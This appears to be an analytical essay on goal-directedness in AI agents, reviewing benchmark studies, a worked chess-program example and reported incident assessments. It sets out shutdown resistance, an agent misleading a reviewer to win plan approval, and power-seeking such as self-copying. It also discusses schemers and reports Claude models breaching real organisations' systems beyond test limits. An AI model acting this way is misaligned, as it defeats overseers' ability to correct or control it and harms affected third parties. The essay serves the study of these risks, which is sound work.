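In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each block as often as it liked. The measurements contained random errors of about 10%, and averaging four of them would halve the error. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17, but its towers average 16.5. Its score is then

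(16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75

Everitt and colleagues also tested separately how well a model could measure, by asking it to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build the towers despite random disturbances, and to do all of this with blocks of unknown height. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

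Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but lost this advantage when they also had to decide what to build. The models' goal-directedness rankings stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something general about each model. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

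The eight models, tested in March and April 2025, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these kept inventing the replies the test program was supposed to give. A reader complained in the forum post *GDM paper* that the measure was already close to its maximum, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. The measure would need harder tasks to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

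The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Post-training may have taught a model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while looking for food. A model with a low score could therefore be pursuing a different goal effectively.

### Moves that fit a mistaken map

A low score can also come from a false belief, as when the mouse chose the worse arm because it didn't know the experimenter had swapped them.

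Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases inside a network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model tried each of 300 grids ten times, and they used a standard route-finding algorithm to determine the best moves. The model chose a best move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. It made no wrong moves in grids without inner walls, but a third of its moves were wrong in the most maze-like ones.

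Rotating the grids, reflecting them, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. We would expect these results from a system whose moves depend on the goal, but not from one that follows a habit such as "go right when possible".

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe on the network's activity to recover a map of what the network represented at each square. The map was about 70% accurate overall and poor at showing walls, but the most likely positions it gave for the goal and the model were on average less than two squares off. They found that 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been best if this map had been accurate. The figure ranged from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones.

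This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the share may be lower than 57.9%, because with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid more often (87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations, the decoded maps matched more moves than the real grid did, though extra locations make a match easier whatever map the model uses.

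The experiments also don't show that the network uses the map. Activation patching changed the network's moves only when it altered every layer at once, either where the network reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Patching a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect.

The written reasoning seemed to change what the network represented. The decoded map was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. A separate probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards (guessing would give 25%). The probe was better at predicting the next five moves in a row before reasoning, but even then it was right only 7.3% of the time (guessing would give 0.1%). This may be because the text holds part of the plan once the model has written out its reasoning, so the network needs to represent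 only the next step.

False beliefs about the grid don't easily explain every mistake. In another test, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the tendency to go for the key came from the network itself, as a habit or one of Turner and Pope's shards might.

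The model could see everything in these grids. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids where it could see only the area it had explored, and GPT-OSS-20B often backtracked for no reason or headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model that they tried only informally, did the same. It reasoned mostly about where it was and neglected what it had already done. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the models had no training on similar problems, which would make this a failure of ability rather than a lack of persistence.

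## What each view implies for analysing AI agents

An ordinary chess program's world model doesn't include its own off-switch. Suppose a programmer adds a state in which the program is off and an action that blocks the switch, and makes the evaluator count shutdown as a loss. The rest of the planning loop stays the same.

### Resistance without a wish to survive

A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The program predicts a 0.9 chance of winning if it stays on, and a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before the game ends. Blocking the switch removes this risk but lowers the 0.9 to 0.85, perhaps because it uses up time on the clock.

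Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

Block the switch: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

The program blocks the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It does so because the risk of shutdown lowers its chance of winning by 0.18, while blocking the switch lowers it by only 0.05.

Other cases confirm that the program doesn't block the switch in order to survive. If it has only a 0.2 chance of winning, leaving the switch alone scores 0.16 and blocking it scores 0.15, so the program leaves it alone. Once the game is over, blocking the switch gains nothing. If shutdown counted as a win, the program would press the switch itself. A program that strongly valued staying on would block the switch in all these cases.

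The result depends on how the evaluator scores shutdown, but no fixed score can make the program indifferent to shutdown throughout a game, because its chance of winning keeps changing. If shutdown scored 0.7 instead of 0, leaving the switch alone would score 0.86, just above the 0.85 for blocking it. But if the program could also press the switch, it would do so whenever its chance of winning fell below 0.7.

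The programmer had to add the switch by hand. A language model has learned from its training text that people switch computers off, so an agent built on one may not need a programmer to add the switch.

### Other questions about the same program

The calculation assumes that the program considers blocking the switch. Someone who thinks that learned values direct the search would question this assumption. A network like AlphaZero's, trained on ordinary games, would not have learned to direct its simulations towards this action. The program might use all its simulations on chess moves and never find the option worth 0.85. If training had included the switch and rewarded the wins that followed from blocking it, the program might keep blocking it even in a lost position.

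An observer would ask which goal best predicts the program's behaviour. "It wants to win" and "it wants to stay on" both predict that it blocks the switch when it is winning. Its behaviour in the lost position and after the game has finished distinguishes them. Without such cases, and if we ignore the time cost, the program would score at least as high on maximum entropy goal-directedness for staying on as for winning, because blocking the switch affects the result only by keeping the program on.

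### What to inspect

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists conditions that an AI system must meet before it seeks power as part of a plan. It must be able to search over plans, its planning must drive what it does, and it must follow its plans through. The plans it considers must include some that involve gaining power in ways people did not intend. It must also care at least a little about the consequences of its actions, over a long enough period to get the power and use it.

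Most of these conditions concern parts that the search view already identifies. In the chess program, a researcher would check whether the world model includes the switch, how the evaluator scores shutdown, and whether changing the world model or the evaluator changes the program's choice. The last check is necessary because a system's output may not follow from the planning it does. Carlsmith notes that a language model might be able to plan without its planning driving its output, and Leela's network found winning moves and then overrode them.

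A researcher who suspects that learned values guide a system's behaviour also needs the training record, which shows what training rewarded and in which situations. An observer can instead vary the system's circumstances without examining its internals. That is enough for a mouse choosing between two arms of a maze, but an agent with internet access can encounter far more situations than anyone can test.

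### How behaviour should generalise

If a system searches for ways to reach a fixed target, it should find new ones in unfamiliar situations, as long as its world model is accurate. If the chess program could run on a spare computer, it would compare moving there with blocking the switch. Behaviour that depends on learned values should generalise less consistently, because an unfamiliar situation may not activate those values, or may activate the wrong ones.

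Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argues that a learned tendency to seek power could spread widely. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or computing resources. Each success strengthens whatever in the network led it to seek that power. Turner concludes that such an agent will probably seek power for itself, as well as to serve its user. In a version on another site, he says only that there is "a decent chance" of this. He compares this tendency with flattery, which models may learn because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

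In a mild case, the agent might reserve slightly more computing time than it needs, "just in case". In an extreme case, it might copy itself to other computers and explain that this protects the user's interests. Turner says we would call this motivated reasoning in a person. The agent could do this without a long-term plot, and it might believe throughout that it was loyal.

The writer Gwern replied that this looks the same as seeking power as a means to an end. An agent that doesn't know what its next task will demand has good reason to keep something in reserve, just as people buy insurance. Gwern added that every agent has to stop calculating and act at some point, and that the action can still serve a purpose, as a muscle contraction does. According to another reader's paraphrase, Turner answered that he was describing an agent whose learned tendencies lead it to seek power even when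 no broader plan calls for it.

Turner predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in new situations without an apparent larger plan. Gwern is right that both accounts fit these predictions. A form of outcome devaluation could help distinguish the accounts. If an agent has finished its work and knows that no more work is coming, extra computing time is useless as a means. An agent that keeps acquiring it may be acting only from habit, so the experimenter should also block its usual methods. If the agent then finds new ways to get computing time, it probably values having it for its own sake.

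Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes two other kinds of system. A fitness-seeker aims at whatever makes training favour it, such as a high reward. A schemer does the same, but only as a means to a long-term goal of its own. Training might favour both because each has a single goal that applies everywhere, and training more often strengthens patterns that are widely useful. But a schemer also has to check whether pleasing its trainers is still the best strategy. If that check is never used in training, the check may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

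An analyst can also avoid the question. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who accepts that a model reliably earns a high reward in training but refuses to predict how it will behave elsewhere. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide where to use the model.

### Whether a veto changes the incentives

The forum participants in the first section disagreed about whether a system would object to a person vetoing its plans. A planner can have a reason to get round a veto without objecting to it. Suppose a reviewer must approve the chess program's plans and rejects any open proposal to block the switch. If the program's world model doesn't include the reviewer, the program proposes blocking the switch, the reviewer rejects the plan, and the program plays on with its 0.72.

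If the model does include the reviewer, the program also searches over ways to describe a plan. Suppose a misleading description gets the plan approved nine times out of ten, and the reviewer switches the program off if they notice the deception.

Mislead the reviewer: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.765

This is higher than 0.72, so the program misleads the reviewer. If the reviewer noticed two times out of ten, misleading them would score 0.68, and the program would leave the switch alone. The veto changes each option's score but not the program's goal.

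Carlsmith calls this kind of measure option control, and distinguishes it from motivation control, which shapes what the system wants. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on the extremes, where people can trust an AI system with any option or can contain it whatever it wants. Societies prevent crime with a mixture of the two, making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. A mixture could work here too. If the program disliked deceiving people enough to take 0.05 off the plan's score, misleading the reviewer would score 0.715, and the program would be honest even with the less careful reviewer.

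Carlsmith also explains that such a balance would fail if a system could easily take power in many different ways, because it would have little to fear from failure and could probably find a way that didn't involve anything it disliked.

If a system relies on stored responses, a reviewer's veto matters mainly during training. Rejections would weaken the responses that led to them, and approvals would strengthen any misleading descriptions the reviewer missed. An observer could look for this by comparing the plans the system submits when it expects a review with those it makes when it doesn't.

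### How a goal could be changed

A goal is easiest to change in a system with what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness. Such a system divides neatly into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to plan. Like Wentworth's general-purpose search, it is retargetable. In a system with messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, much as in shard theory, and it is hard to separate the system's goals from its knowledge and abilities.

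Carlsmith sees this as a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. Someone can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but can also walk past a jar of cookies and take one without having decided to. Varied environments favour planning, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model, but a trader who only needs to know the bond market may do better with good instincts than by reasoning through every trade.

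In one of Carlsmith's examples, two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed in this way, a system that only pretends to share its trainers' aims may perform worse than one that does share them. He acknowledges that plenty of people, such as spies, work well for purely instrumental reasons.

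Messiness also makes it less likely that one small adjustment by gradient descent could give a network a harmful goal and immediately turn all its abilities towards it. But a developer would find it just as hard to correct a bad goal with a small adjustment.

Turner also points out that an agent that gathers resources for its user may act identically in training to one that gathers them for itself. Rewarding the result, or the visible steps towards it, could therefore strengthen either motive. He is more hopeful about rewards that depend on the network's internal activity, where the two motives might look different.

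Clean goals also have a disadvantage, because they can give a system a reason to resist being changed. If the chess program expects to play many more games and learns that a programmer plans to edit it so that it loses them, it has a reason to prevent the edit. Similarly, the planning mouse might refuse a pill that removed its taste for cheese. A system with no run-time search cannot reason this way, although training might have taught it a response with the same effect.

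### Does the program have interests?

A program's blocking of its off-switch is poor evidence that shutdown would harm it, even though the behaviour looks like self-defence. The same calculation would lead the program to press the switch itself if doing so counted as a win. The program may still have interests, but its resistance to shutdown is not a reliable sign of them.

Few people think that beating a chess program harms it, even though defeat frustrates its goal of winning. Shutdown may frustrate that goal too, but this doesn't seem enough to show that shutdown harms the program. Theories that base welfare on satisfied desires need to explain which goals count as desires. A lasting concern that shapes what a system thinks about seems a better candidate than a score in a chess program's evaluator. Those who think that caring comes from having to stay alive would look for endogenous goals,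 which arise from a system's own needs, and a chess program has no such needs.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) treats AI systems as artefacts in Aristotle's sense, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. A bed, for example, is for sleeping on because people gave it that purpose, not because of anything in the wood. Once an artefact has an end, it needs whatever is necessary to achieve it, so a system built to win a game has to stay switched on. Fourie therefore advises people to manage tendencies such as self-preservation as features of advanced AI systems, rather than treat them as faults that engineers can eliminate.

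A system may have something to lose even if its ends came from someone else, although the article, which is about governance and not moral status, might suggest otherwise. If parents deliberately instil an ambition in a child, the child can still suffer when the ambition fails. Whether anything similar is true of an AI system depends partly on whether it can feel, and we can't establish that by describing its search or successfully predicting its behaviour.

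### Models that took real systems for simulations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional exercise. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

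Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic had taken such statements largely at face value and described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When separate copies of the model were shown individual pieces of the evidence, they judged that 79% came from real systems, whereas the model had said this of only about 1% during the incident.

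On the search view, a false world model may have caused the harm. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record with altered evidence. At one of these points, just before the model committed to a harmful plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, with or without the stronger signs. An explicit statement that the system was real stopped the model from carrying out the original plan, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

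If a planner's stated belief changes but its behaviour doesn't, the statement may not report the belief that guides its choices, or the planner's evaluator may give too little weight to harm. Anthropic's tests don't settle which explanation is right. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as private, compared with 13% otherwise, so its statements are an unreliable guide to its beliefs. Attempts to read those beliefs from its internal activity gave only weak evidence.

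Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model acted against its target about 69% of the time, but this fell to 23% with a notice on the system that access was not permitted, and to zero with a direct instruction. Its actions seem to have depended more on whether it believed it had permission than on whether it believed the company was real.

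Anthropic describes a "momentum effect" that is relevant to the view that values direct the search. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The instruction was still in the text, but the model's own recent activity seems to have weakened its influence, which would not happen in a simple planner with a stable evaluator.

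Training may have contributed to this persistence. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Another incident, involving an internal research model, provides some evidence that being able to stop matters. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where its original target had become unavailable and let it end the task without penalty, it always ended the task within four turns.

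Agents can behave this way without a false belief about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

### Is agency the wrong category?

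SJ Beard, who studies existential risk, argued in 2026 that safety researchers are misled when they treat agency as a natural kind, a category that exists in the world independently of people's interests. Beard compares agency with personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that questions about whether someone is the same person over time are really questions about other facts, such as psychological connections. Similarly, Beard thinks that calling something an agent summarises many facts about how it makes decisions, and that this summary works well for people but may mislead us about AI.

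In Beard's view, the mistake encourages researchers to see a utility maximiser as the ideal agent and everything else as an imperfect version of it. The usual argument for this ideal is that inconsistent agents lose out through bad trades. Beard replies that an agent can leave some options unranked without losing out. Someone might have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer, even if one became slightly worse. A series of swaps could then leave this person a worse writer than at the start, but they can avoid this by refusing every swap that isn't a clear improvement.

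Beard also worries that the ideal could become self-fulfilling. If researchers describe AI systems as relentless maximisers, their descriptions may enter the training data or influence how developers train the next systems. Beard mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard once told people working with enriched uranium to treat it like a mule that wants to kick them. This advice was useful and had no effect on the uranium, but a similar description of an AI system could change the system.

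One reader objected that many accounts of agency don't involve utility maximisation, so Beard's criticism of that ideal leaves the wider concept of agency intact. Another replied that businesses will pay for AI systems that can run companies or trade shares by themselves, whatever safety researchers think of the concept. Those researchers would then have to deal with goal-pursuing systems built by people who care less about safety. Beard accepted that these pressures exist but thought this account was incomplete, because companies also depend on loyalty, status and other motives that simple economic models leave out.

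Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that safety research is about goals from the start. People want AI to achieve goals for them, they worry about systems with bad goals, and stopping those systems is itself a goal. A commenter on Adam Shimi's behavioural definition similarly argued that building AI to do what people want assumes that people want things. Beard largely agreed with Kosoy but questioned whether giving a system a goal is the only way to make it useful. People often direct institutions through vague missions, social norms, and checks and balances. Beard admits to not having a worked-out alternative yet.

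Beard's criticism doesn't undermine the off-switch calculation, which requires only a search, a world model that includes the switch, and an evaluator that counts shutdown as a loss. A chess program with these parts doesn't also have to belong to a special category of agents. Beard's warning applies when someone calls a system an agent and infers that it will resist shutdown without checking whether it has anything like these parts.
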